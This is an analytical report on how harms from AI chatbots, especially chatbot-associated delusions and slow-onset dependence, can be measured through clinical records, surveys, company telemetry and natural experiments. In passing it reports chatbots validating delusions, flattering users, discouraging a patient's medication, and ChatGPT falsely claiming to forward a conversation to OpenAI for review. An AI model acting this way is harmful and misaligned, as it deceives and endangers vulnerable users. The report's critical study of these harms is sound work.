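As of late 2026, there was no sign of a standing sentinel network for harms from AI. The BPSU's studies from 2021 to 2025 covered topics such as button batteries and near-fatal asthma, but not chatbots. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *CAPSS studies* page lists no study of AI either.

Adding a condition to an existing surveillance network can cost little. CAPSS and the BPSU ran a joint study of avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder, in which people eat so little or so narrow a range of food that their health suffers, with funding of up to £45,502. But surveillance didn't begin until 2021, eight years after the diagnosis was introduced in 2013.

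Both networks cover only young people, while many people with chatbot-associated delusions are adults. McWilliams and colleagues point out that even a 17-year-old with psychosis may be treated by an adult team that specialises in first episodes. Those teams would make a better panel for detecting this harm.

The case definition would need care too. It would be better to use the monthly email to ask a limited number of clinics for every first episode of psychosis, and to put the questions about chatbots in the questionnaire. Researchers could then compare chatbot use in these patients with use in similar people who are well, much as Herbst's team compared DES use by the patients' mothers with DES use by the other mothers. If doctors were asked instead to report "delusions caused by a chatbot", each would have to judge the cause, and there would be no earlier years for comparison.

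Such a network would have data on how many people live in its area, but not on how many use a chatbot or how heavily. Its rates would therefore be per resident, and could rise simply because more people used chatbots. A survey of chatbot use in the same area would help show whether the risk to each user had changed.

A sentinel network is less useful for detecting the slower harms. People rarely go to a clinic because they have lost a skill, and paediatricians could hardly report every child with delayed speech or poor social skills.

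### Searching clinical notes

Without a network, researchers have searched notes that clinicians had already written. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025) studied 53,974 people who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each that ChatGPT had suggested, such as "Chat GTP". They found 181 notes on 126 patients.

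Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled doubtful cases by discussion. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed the mental health of 38 patients. Eleven of these had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. The criteria were broad enough to include a patient whose delusion featured a chatbot or who had asked one about suicide methods. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to ease loneliness or learn about their illness.

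The search could find only what staff had written down, and nobody had asked the patients systematically about chatbots. The 126 patients are about one in 430. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports that more than a third of British adults in an October 2025 survey had used a chatbot for mental health support. The populations and dates differ, but the gap is so wide that the Danish notes must miss most chatbot use.

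Søren Østergaard, who led the Danish research, calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He is probably right that many more went unrecorded, although the notes must also miss much harmless or helpful use. Mentions of chatbots rose over the period, and he attributes part of the rise in harmful cases to greater awareness among staff. The study can't separate the effect of awareness from a real increase in harm, and the researchers say it does not provide a rate of harm.

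An American search dealt only with psychosis. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, used the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched progress notes for AI-related keywords, kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, and removed incidental matches by hand. That left 73 patients, whom two raters sorted into three groups:

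| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that seemed to worsen psychosis | 28 | 17 |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 |

The raters agreed on 86% of their classifications, and a third person decided the rest. This scheme is stricter than the Danish one because it does not count people who merely believe an AI is spying on them as people a chatbot made worse.

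Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable to chatbots. That is possible, but doctors may also take a fuller history from someone who is psychotic for the first time, and so be more likely to hear about chatbot use. If a patient has had schizophrenia for ten years, doctors may attribute a relapse to the schizophrenia.

People can have a history of mental illness before their first psychotic episode. Of the 28 patients, 16 had already been in a psychiatric hospital and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. The raters concluded that a chatbot had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, while in 18 it had amplified existing symptoms. If they are right, chatbots worsen an illness more often than they start one. However, the raters had only clinical notes, which do not reliably show whether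 the symptoms or the heavy chatbot use came first.

Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. This is weak evidence against GPT-4o. About 23 of the study's 40 months came after the release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in that period. Chatbot use and news coverage were also growing.

Both searches would have found more if clinicians had asked every patient about chatbots. Bergson and colleagues recommend such routine questions, and *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* offers a structure for them, with topics including why patients use AI, how attached they are to it and how it affects their daily life. Recorded cases would then jump, much as cases of the DES cancer did once a registry was set up to collect them. Researchers would need to know when each clinic began asking, or they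 could mistake the jump for a new harm.

### Does the Vanderbilt figure match OpenAI's?

The 28 Vanderbilt patients are 0.013% of the 215,712. Bergson and colleagues write that this "converges" with OpenAI's published estimates, but the three figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, 0.013% | Patients with psychosis that chatbot use seemed to worsen | All mental health patients | About 40 months |
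| OpenAI, 0.07% | Users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania | Active users | One week |
| OpenAI, 0.01% | Messages showing such signs | All messages | One week |

We can't compare a weekly share with a total over 40 months unless we know how long people show the signs. If the same 0.07% of users showed them every week, the share over 40 months would still be 0.07%, about five times the Vanderbilt figure. If each affected user instead showed them for a single four-week period, about 44 different groups of users would show them over the 40 months, and the share would be about 3%, more than 200 times the Vanderbilt figure.

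The share of messages is numerically closer, but it can't be turned into a share of people, because one person in crisis might send two messages a week and another two thousand.

Even if the periods matched, the two figures would count different people. OpenAI's includes users who would have been ill without a chatbot, whereas Vanderbilt's counts only people whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen. Vanderbilt's denominator also includes people who never used a chatbot and patients with anxiety or depression but no psychosis. If, hypothetically, 5% of the patients had a psychotic disorder, the share of cases among them would be 0.26%, twenty times the share among all patients.

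Such a match can easily arise by chance. The 38 Danish patients are 0.07% of the 53,974, the same percentage as OpenAI's figure for weekly users, but the Danish total includes eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and covers almost three years. The Vanderbilt match is no better evidence that either figure is right.

### Asking clinicians what they have seen

A survey can reach far more clinicians than a single hospital employs. In April 2026, the American Psychological Association (APA) surveyed licensed psychologists who were treating patients. It invited 22,455 psychologists, of whom 19,727 remained after it removed duplicates and bounced emails (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap as patients increasingly turn to AI*). Of these, only 1,242 (6.3%) completed the survey.

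About 77% of psychologists surveyed had patients who talked to them about using AI for mental health. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% reported patients becoming dependent on one and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions, according to the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. In the same group, 68% noticed patients feeling supported or validated by a chatbot.

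It would be a mistake to conclude that 15% of chatbot users, or even 15% of these patients, develop delusions. A psychologist with one such patient and a psychologist with ten each count once. The share also depends on how many patients each psychologist sees. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 patients develop distorted thinking linked to a chatbot. The probability of having seen at least one case among *n* patients is then

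1 − (1 − 0.003)ⁿ

or about 14% for a psychologist who has seen 50 patients and 45% for one who has seen 200. The risk to each patient is the same in both cases. Two clinicians may also report the same patient, and people who use chatbots but never see a psychologist do not appear at all.

The low response rate adds to the uncertainty, since psychologists who had seen a problem may have been more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely, the 15% would fall to about 8% among all psychologists with such patients. The 15% could also be too low, if those who saw the most troubled patients had the least time for surveys.

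Smaller surveys are even harder to interpret. The Society of Digital Psychiatry asked clinicians whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms were influenced by AI, and 31 of the 93 who answered said yes. But its report describes the result as the share who had encountered someone using AI for mental health, either directly or through a close colleague, which is a much broader category. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to *The New York Times* in January 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). Such accounts add detail about individual patients but don't show how common these cases are.

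The APA survey suggests that many clinicians are seeing these problems. It would be more informative as a sentinel network, in which the same psychologists report every month how many patients they saw and how many of those had the problem.

### Estimating the cases nobody recorded

If two sources record the same kind of case, their overlap can be used to estimate how many cases both missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Knowles, Smith and colleagues (2006) explain it with fish in *Using multiple sources to improve and measure case ascertainment in surveillance studies*. Someone nets some fish from a pond, marks them, puts them back and nets the pond again. A smaller share of marked fish in the second catch means more unmarked fish in the pond.

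Suppose that clinicians in a region report 40 patients with chatbot-associated delusions. A separate search of health records finds 60, and 12 patients are in both groups. The clinicians therefore reported 12 of the 60 patients in the records, or 20%. If they caught 20% of all cases, their 40 reports imply a total of 200:

N = (40 × 60) / 12 = 200

Between them, the two sources found 40 + 60 − 12 = 88 different people. The estimate is that they missed another 112.

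The calculation assumes the sources are independent, meaning that a patient in one is no more or less likely to be in the other. Suppose there are really 400 cases. Independent sources of this size would share about six patients. But a psychiatrist who asks about chatbots may both report the case and write a careful note, which could raise the overlap to 12. The calculation would then give 200 cases, half the true number.

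The estimate can also be too high. In seven joint studies, CAPSS and the BPSU told doctors to report the same patients in parallel, but McWilliams and colleagues found that only 47 of 1,211 confirmed cases were reported to both. Four of the studies had no overlap, so the formula would divide by zero. Perhaps many of the children saw only one kind of specialist, or each specialist thought the other should report the case. If the overlap in the invented example were 3 for a reason like this, the estimate would be 800.

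Knowles and colleagues list three more conditions. Researchers must be able to match patients between the sources, nobody may enter or leave the population during the study, and every case must be equally likely to turn up in a given source. They doubt that health care ever fully meets the last condition or the independence assumption. Only six of the 59 BPSU studies they reviewed had tried the method.

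For chatbots, the estimate would probably be too low. A patient whom nobody asks about chatbots is likely to be missing from both sources, so the two sources would overlap more than independent ones would. The 200 would also exclude people who never seek care, such as someone who became deluded and recovered at home.

### Linking clinicians' reports to transcripts

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose a system for collecting new cases as they occur. Clinicians would briefly report each suspected episode and invite the patient to donate the chatbot transcript. Ideally, researchers would then link the report and transcript to later events in the patient's health records, such as hospital admissions, detention under mental health law, medication changes and self-harm.

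Shah and Morrin show what a transcript can add. Their patient, a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history, became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He spent much of the following week talking to ChatGPT, and later gave his doctors a transcript. In it, the chatbot told him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but also affirmed his grandiose ideas and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. The conversation began after he took the drugs, which Shah and Morrin consider the more likely cause of his illness. A clinician who had only a note saying "uses ChatGPT" could have drawn a much more alarming conclusion.

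Dated transcripts could also help show which model was involved in a slow harm, because researchers could match them to model versions and look for when the conversation changed. The transcripts might still be incomplete. Shah and Morrin, for example, could not rule out that their patient had asked for more supportive answers in a separate chat.

Morrin and colleagues expect the system to move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". To do that, it would need transcripts from similar people who stayed well. If 80% of the donated transcripts contained flattery, that would mean little if 75% of the transcripts from people who stayed well did too. It would also need an estimate of how many people in the area use chatbots and how much. Even among patients in care, estimates of use for mental health are "largely absent", according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots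 for Mental Health Issues*.

Linking chatbot transcripts to health records carries considerable privacy risks. People tell chatbots about their jobs, families and illnesses, so a transcript can identify someone even after researchers remove the name. It may also contain secrets of relatives who never agreed to take part. Morrin and colleagues propose collecting as little data as possible, anonymising it, storing identifiers separately, and letting researchers work on it only in secure settings with strict access controls. But somebody must still keep a key to link each transcript to the health record, and heavy editing could remove the details that show how a delusion developed.

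Consent is harder still, because a person in the middle of a psychotic episode may be unable to give it. Doctors would often have to wait until the patient recovered to ask for the transcript, and some patients would refuse or would already have deleted it. The collection would then contain too many people who recovered well and too few who stayed ill or died. Doctors could submit the brief clinical report immediately, so a warning would not have to wait for consent to share the transcript.

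## What can a company see in its own usage data?

The company that runs a chatbot already has its users' conversations, with the date and model version of each, while doctors may wait months for a patient's consent to read a single transcript. These records are telemetry, the data a company collects automatically about how people use its product. Telemetry also includes the number of people exposed, which case reports and clinics lack.

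### From conversations to a rate

Companies use software to review conversations because no staff could read the messages of hundreds of millions of people. They write a taxonomy, a guide to the signs to look for. A classifier, often a language model given the taxonomy as instructions, then labels a sample of conversations. People check some of the labels, and the company adds up the results, for example by user and by week.

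Each step affects the rate. OpenAI's taxonomy treats an isolated delusion as less severe than psychosis or mania. Its estimate for psychosis and mania might therefore exclude a man who is sure he has found a revolutionary formula but otherwise behaves normally, even though case reports describe many people like him.

Counting the users who have at least one flagged message can also mislead, because the classifier has more chances to flag heavy users by mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags one message in 100,000. Over a week, it would wrongly flag about 0.02% of people who send 20 messages and 0.5% of people who send 500. Heavy users would seem to be at 25 times the risk even if nobody was ill.

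The best-known figures of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

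Some users belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The percentages are small, but Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) points out that 0.15% of 900 million weekly users would be 1.35 million people. The same calculation gives 630,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The share of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania is a seventh of the share of users who do. If the affected users wrote as much as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages would show signs, which suggests they show them regularly. If they wrote five times as much, it would be about one in 35, which suggests they show them only now and then during very heavy use. OpenAI could show which is closer to the truth by publishing the number of flagged messages per affected user.

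OpenAI calls these figures its best current estimates and warns that later ones "may not be directly comparable" because its tools keep changing. It does not seem to have published any later figures. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a new count of weekly users but no new rates, and Michigan Public was still using the old rates in August.

In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). Its figures show that teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% used ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. Without a second set of prevalence estimates, outsiders can't tell whether the signs of illness or attachment are becoming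 more common.

### Rare signs and false flags

When a sign is rare, most of the cases that even a good classifier flags can be false alarms. For example, if 0.07% of a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, there are 700 real cases. A classifier whose recall (the share of real cases it flags) is 90% would flag 630 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, it would add about 1,000 false alarms, and its precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) would be about 39%. If it wrongly flagged 0.2%, its precision would be about 24%.

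| | 0.1% wrongly flagged | 0.2% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 630 | 630 |
| Other users flagged | 999 | 1,999 |
| All flags | 1,629 | 2,629 |
| Precision | 39% | 24% |

In the first column, about three in five flags are wrong, and the flagged share of users (0.16%) is more than double the true rate. The second column has 61% more flags for the same users. A slightly looser definition in the taxonomy could cause that increase, which would look like a surge in illness on a chart.

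A company can correct for false flags if it knows how often they occur:

true rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (recall − false-flag rate)

With the numbers in the first column, the formula gives (0.163% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.07%. But this estimate is accurate only if the company knows the false-flag rate almost exactly. If the company assumes 0.1% when the real rate is 0.15%, the formula gives about 0.13%, nearly twice the true figure.

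Reviewers can estimate precision to within about five percentage points by reading only 400 flagged cases chosen at random. Recall is much harder to measure. In the example, the 70 missed cases are spread among 998,371 unflagged users, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 14,000 users to find one.

OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off between precision and recall and compares it to testing for a rare disease. In its announcement, it doesn't give a figure for either or specify whether the 0.07% is the raw flagged share or a corrected estimate.

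Experts also disagree about how to judge the same conversations. OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were unacceptable, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the clinicians' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. The King's College London raters reached about the same level when they classified accounts of delusions. A company will find it hard to show that a classifier is more reliable than the human judgements it has to match.

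A company that improves its classifier could keep old and new figures comparable by running both versions on the same conversations for a few weeks and publishing both results. Readers could then see how much of any change in the figures came from the new classifier.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has allowed a more detailed look at conversations with its chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs about reality, or to make moral judgements or take actions that don't reflect their own values.

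The researchers used a method called Clio, which let them study the conversations without reading them. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe and described what happened in it. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone word for word. One summary describes Claude replying "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" to people who believed others were secretly watching them.

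Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common of the three severe types, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This type includes conversations in which Claude made up information as well as those in which it confirmed a delusion, so the figure isn't a rate of delusions. It also can't be compared with OpenAI's similar figure of 0.07%, which is a share of people rather than conversations.

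The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. If more programmers signed up, the overall rate would fall even if the risk within each topic stayed the same.

On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard for a four-level scale, because it counts a conversation as a match when the human chose "moderate" and the model chose "severe". Moderate cases are likely to outnumber severe ones, so if the model rated even a small share of them "severe", the 0.076% could be well above the true rate of severe cases.

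Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

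The new models might have behaved worse, but the rates rose gradually over several months rather than jumping at the release. Personal topics also became more common, but the rates rose within those topics too, so the change in topics can't fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

Better models could even have caused the rise by making fewer ordinary mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations include 30 problematic ones and 300 in which users complained about a basic error. If a better model avoids those errors and the 300 users leave no rating, the same 30 are now among 700 rated conversations, and their share rises from 3% to 4.3%. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the trend to any one cause, which seems right given how many explanations fit.

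Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude. Users who still hold a false belief have no reason to complain about the chatbot that encouraged it. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their own values, and many of these users expressed regret.

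A company that relies on complaints would therefore miss much of this harm. Training a model to win approval could make the problem worse, and user ratings may have contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025. But the evidence on preferences is limited, because people rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more sceptical Claude.

For slow-onset harms, the study's main weakness is that it treats each conversation separately, so it can't show one person's beliefs hardening over six months. It also leaves out most skill loss by definition, which the researchers compare to forgetting how to navigate by the stars because of GPS. They count a lost skill only if it affects someone's ability to see the world accurately or act on their values, so a programmer's loss of the ability to find bugs unaided would probably not count.

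### Measuring what the chatbot does

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft argue that companies should stop trying to infer harm from conversations and instead detect risky behaviour by the chatbot. They reason that one affectionate reply may do no damage but hundreds may, depending on the user, and that telemetry doesn't record the damage.

They chose eight behaviours. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, human experiences, a body or emotions. In the others, it tells users that it needs them to stay, presents itself as a substitute for human relationships, promises to agree with users regardless of the evidence, or helps them invade someone's privacy.

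To train the detectors, the researchers collected 47,062 replies from three models, using prompts designed to provoke these behaviours. Language models labelled the replies, and a human who checked 2,959 of the labels agreed with 92.4%. In the best system, a lightweight classifier picks out suspicious replies and a language model makes the final decision. On replies the human had labelled, this system reached a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.76. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifier cut calls to the language model by 97%, which would make constant monitoring much cheaper.

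Precision would probably be lower in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many examples of the behaviours in the test. If a quarter of the test labels were positive, the system wrongly flagged about 4% of the negatives. At the same error rate, precision would fall to about 8% if only one everyday reply in 200 showed a given behaviour. The real fall may be smaller, because everyday replies are probably easier to judge than ones designed to be difficult.

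This approach is attractive for slow harms because it could measure each user's dose. A company could count how many such replies a user received over a year, much as a pharmacy's records show how many pills someone collected. Akpinar and colleagues found that in DelusionEval, a set of longer conversations, the behaviours often occurred together and continued from one reply to the next, so some users may receive far larger doses than others.

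The list of behaviours has a serious gap. Sharma and colleagues found that the chatbot most often distorted reality by validating what users already believed, but the list from Akpinar and colleagues covers agreement only when the chatbot promises it unconditionally. A chatbot could repeatedly confirm a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them and still get a perfect score, as long as it never made such a promise. Akpinar and colleagues also have no data on harm to users, so they can't show that removing the eight behaviours would protect anyone.

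Donated transcripts let researchers look for both warning signs and harm without the company's help. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from two AI companion apps, Character.AI and Replika. Of 303 adult users in an earlier survey, 167 had agreed to donate their data. The researchers excluded screenshots and pure role-play, which left 114 conversations from 110 people.

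Annotators found at least one sign of emotional overreliance, such as difficulty disengaging or leaving important judgements to the AI, in 63.2% of the conversations (about 72) and observable harm in 10.5% (about 12). At most about one in six conversations with a warning sign therefore also showed harm, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companion apps respond to repeated and combined signs rather than single ones. They also found that freely available models could detect 12 of the 14 overreliance behaviours satisfactorily in at least one setup.

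Role-play would be a problem for any company that tried this on all its users. The researchers removed 41 of 155 transcripts by hand because they consisted only of storytelling, in which "I can't live without you" may be a line of dialogue. Most of the donated histories with usable dates were also too short to show a dependence that takes months to develop. Across these 63 people, the average history covered 92 days, but the median was 0.1 days, or less than three hours.

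### Connecting one conversation to the next

OpenAI has begun linking separate conversations so it can catch danger that builds up gradually. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. If a user mentions wanting to die in one chat and later asks an ambiguous question about medicines in another, ChatGPT can use the note when it answers.

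In OpenAI's tests, the rate of safe replies in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, it improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also used simulated high-risk conversations, so they don't measure how many real users the summaries protected.

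The summaries show that a company can follow a risk across conversations, which the Anthropic study could not do. But they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Summaries kept long enough to prevent a crisis may still be deleted too soon to show dependence growing over a year. Keeping them longer would mean storing sensitive notes about people, and some of those notes would be wrong, since the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations.

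### Who reads the flagged chats?

Human reviewers can't keep up with flags on this scale. To spend five minutes on each of the 1.35 million people a week in the suicide estimate, OpenAI would need more than 3,000 reviewers working 35 hours a week, even with no false flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that is falling behind in reviewing millions of ChatGPT messages.

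A small team can still measure how common a sign is, because reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen flags is enough to estimate what share of them are correct. But the team can't help everyone who is flagged. It should probably handle the most urgent messages first, and if it does, it will rarely get to someone who is slowly withdrawing from friends.

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that OpenAI also has people read users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve its models. This work is separate from safety review, and someone judging the quality of answers may have no instructions to look for signs of illness.

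The case of Allan Brooks shows that software can detect a developing delusion. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged his belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. With Brooks's permission, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler later analysed more than a million words of the conversation, and he reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. That doesn't show whether anyone at the company saw a flag at the time. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review.

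An outside test in October 2026 raised similar doubts about the alerts to parents that OpenAI had promised as part of ChatGPT for Teens, announced that August. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and received no alerts. If each account had even a 50% chance of triggering an alert, the probability of getting none from 12 accounts would be about 1 in 4,000.

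OpenAI replied that linked accounts can take hours to activate and that most of the tests had probably ended before then, according to 凤凰网. The testers said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that the only accounts that triggered alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations. If OpenAI is right, the tests are little evidence of how well the alerts work once active, though parents would still get no alerts for the first few hours. The company could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many conversations it flagged, how many alerts it sent and how long each alert took.

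### What the logs leave out

Telemetry records what people type, but slow harms often happen outside the chat. A log may show that someone talks to a chatbot for four hours a day, but not that she has stopped seeing her sister or lost her job, unless she mentions it. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs, and they think their figures are probably a lower bound because people may never return to describe what happened. To learn more about users' emotional well-being, OpenAI worked with MIT to survey more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people, according to MIT Media Lab's *what openai did when chatgpt users lost touch with reality*.

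The worst-affected users may also disappear from the data. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis in January, and by February 200 of them are in hospital or have had a relative take away their phone. If nothing else changes, the weekly rate falls from 0.07% to 0.05%, and the chatbot appears to have become safer. A company could test for this by checking whether flagged users leave sooner than similar users who weren't flagged. It still wouldn't know whether those who left had recovered, switched to a rival or died.

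The logs also don't show what the same people would have been like without the chatbot. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so some users would plan suicide in any given week whatever product they used. The same problem affects OpenAI's claims of success. According to 凤凰网, it reported that nearly half of teenagers' conversations with a break reminder paused or ended within five minutes, and presented this as a sign that its measures were working. Many of those conversations would have stopped by then anyway, and a comparison with a randomly chosen group that got no reminder would show how many.

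Outsiders can rarely check these figures, because the company holds the conversations, writes the definitions and decides what to publish. It also has a commercial interest in the results. Outside researchers have to rely on donated transcripts and test accounts unless a law gives them access to the data.

Despite these gaps, telemetry is far faster than the other sources. Anthropic's sample ended on 19 December 2025, and the results came out in January. The Vanderbilt search drew on more than three years of patient records to find 28 cases. A company could run its classifier every day and notice within a week if a new model began confirming users' delusions more often.

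Companies have an exact record of each user's exposure, down to the hour. That record helps detect a slow harm only if the company keeps it for as long as the harm takes to appear. If a company deletes its logs after a few months, nobody can later find out which models someone used in the two years before falling ill. The company could instead delete the conversations and keep a small weekly record for each user, with the time spent, the model versions and the number of risky replies.

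## Can staggered launches and sudden withdrawals show cause and effect?

A natural experiment can help show how users would have fared without a product, which a company's logs can't do. Events outside the users' control determine who gets the product and when, which allows a comparison close to a trial. For example, a product may reach one town a year before the next, or a regulator may suddenly block it in one country.

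### Difference-in-differences

Suppose the average score on a symptom questionnaire rises from 10 to 12 in a town where a product arrives, and from 10 to 11 in a similar town without it. Researchers subtract the second change from the first:

(12 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 1

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The answer of 1 is correct only if the two towns would have changed by the same amount without the product, an assumption called parallel trends. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because nobody can observe how the first town would have changed without the product.

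Eckles (2023) explains in *thefacebook and mental health trends* that the assumption is easier to believe when both towns start at a similar level. If the first town's score had gone from 20 to 22 and the second's from 10 to 11, the calculation would still give 1. But both scores would have risen by 10%, so a common cause that raises scores proportionally could explain the whole difference.

Researchers can also run an event-study check, which tracks the gap between the towns in each period before and after the launch. If the gap was widening before the product arrived, the product probably doesn't fully explain any later widening. A steady gap before the launch is reassuring, but in a small sample the margin of error can hide an earlier trend. The check also can't rule out some other change at the same time as the launch.

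Spillovers occur when a product affects people who don't have it. If half a point of the second town's rise came from contact with users in the first, the true effect is 1.5 rather than 1. Spillovers also happen within a town, for example when someone sees less of a friend who now spends that time with a chatbot. Comparing whole towns includes that loss, but comparing users with non-users in the same town misses it.

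Slow harms create a further problem when early adopters serve as the comparison group for late adopters. Suppose a product adds 1 point to symptom scores in its first year and 3 points by its second, and nothing else changes.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A (product arrives in year 1) | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Town B (product arrives in year 2) | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Between years 1 and 2, Town B's score rises by 1 and Town A's by 2. If researchers use Town A as the comparison, they estimate an effect of −1, so a harmful product seems to protect people. The standard method previously mixed such comparisons with sound ones. Economists have since developed methods that exclude the flawed ones, but these methods have no valid comparison group once every town has the product. A staggered launch can therefore reveal a harm cleanly only if the harm appears before the last group gets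 access. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to most of the world at once, which left researchers almost no time to compare people with and without access.

### Facebook's spread across American colleges

Facebook launched at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it opened to the public in September 2006. Students needed an email address from a participating college to join, so access began abruptly at each one. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile.

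Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used Facebook's staggered launch across colleges as a natural experiment. They found launch dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, and combined them with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008. The survey had no questions about Facebook, so they compared colleges with and without access rather than users with non-users.

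They found that Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% range of about 0.02 to 0.15. They estimated that this was equivalent to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%. The effect on the index was about 22% of the effect that other research has found for losing a job. The event-study check showed no sign that mental health at the colleges had been diverging before the launch.

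The harm also seemed to grow with time. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that five semesters of access to Facebook raised a student's probability of a depression diagnosis by about 32%. But the newer methods could follow the colleges for only two semesters after launch, because by then no colleges without Facebook were left to compare them with. When the researchers applied the older method semester by semester, the estimated effect stayed flat after launch, much as we would expect from the example of the two towns.

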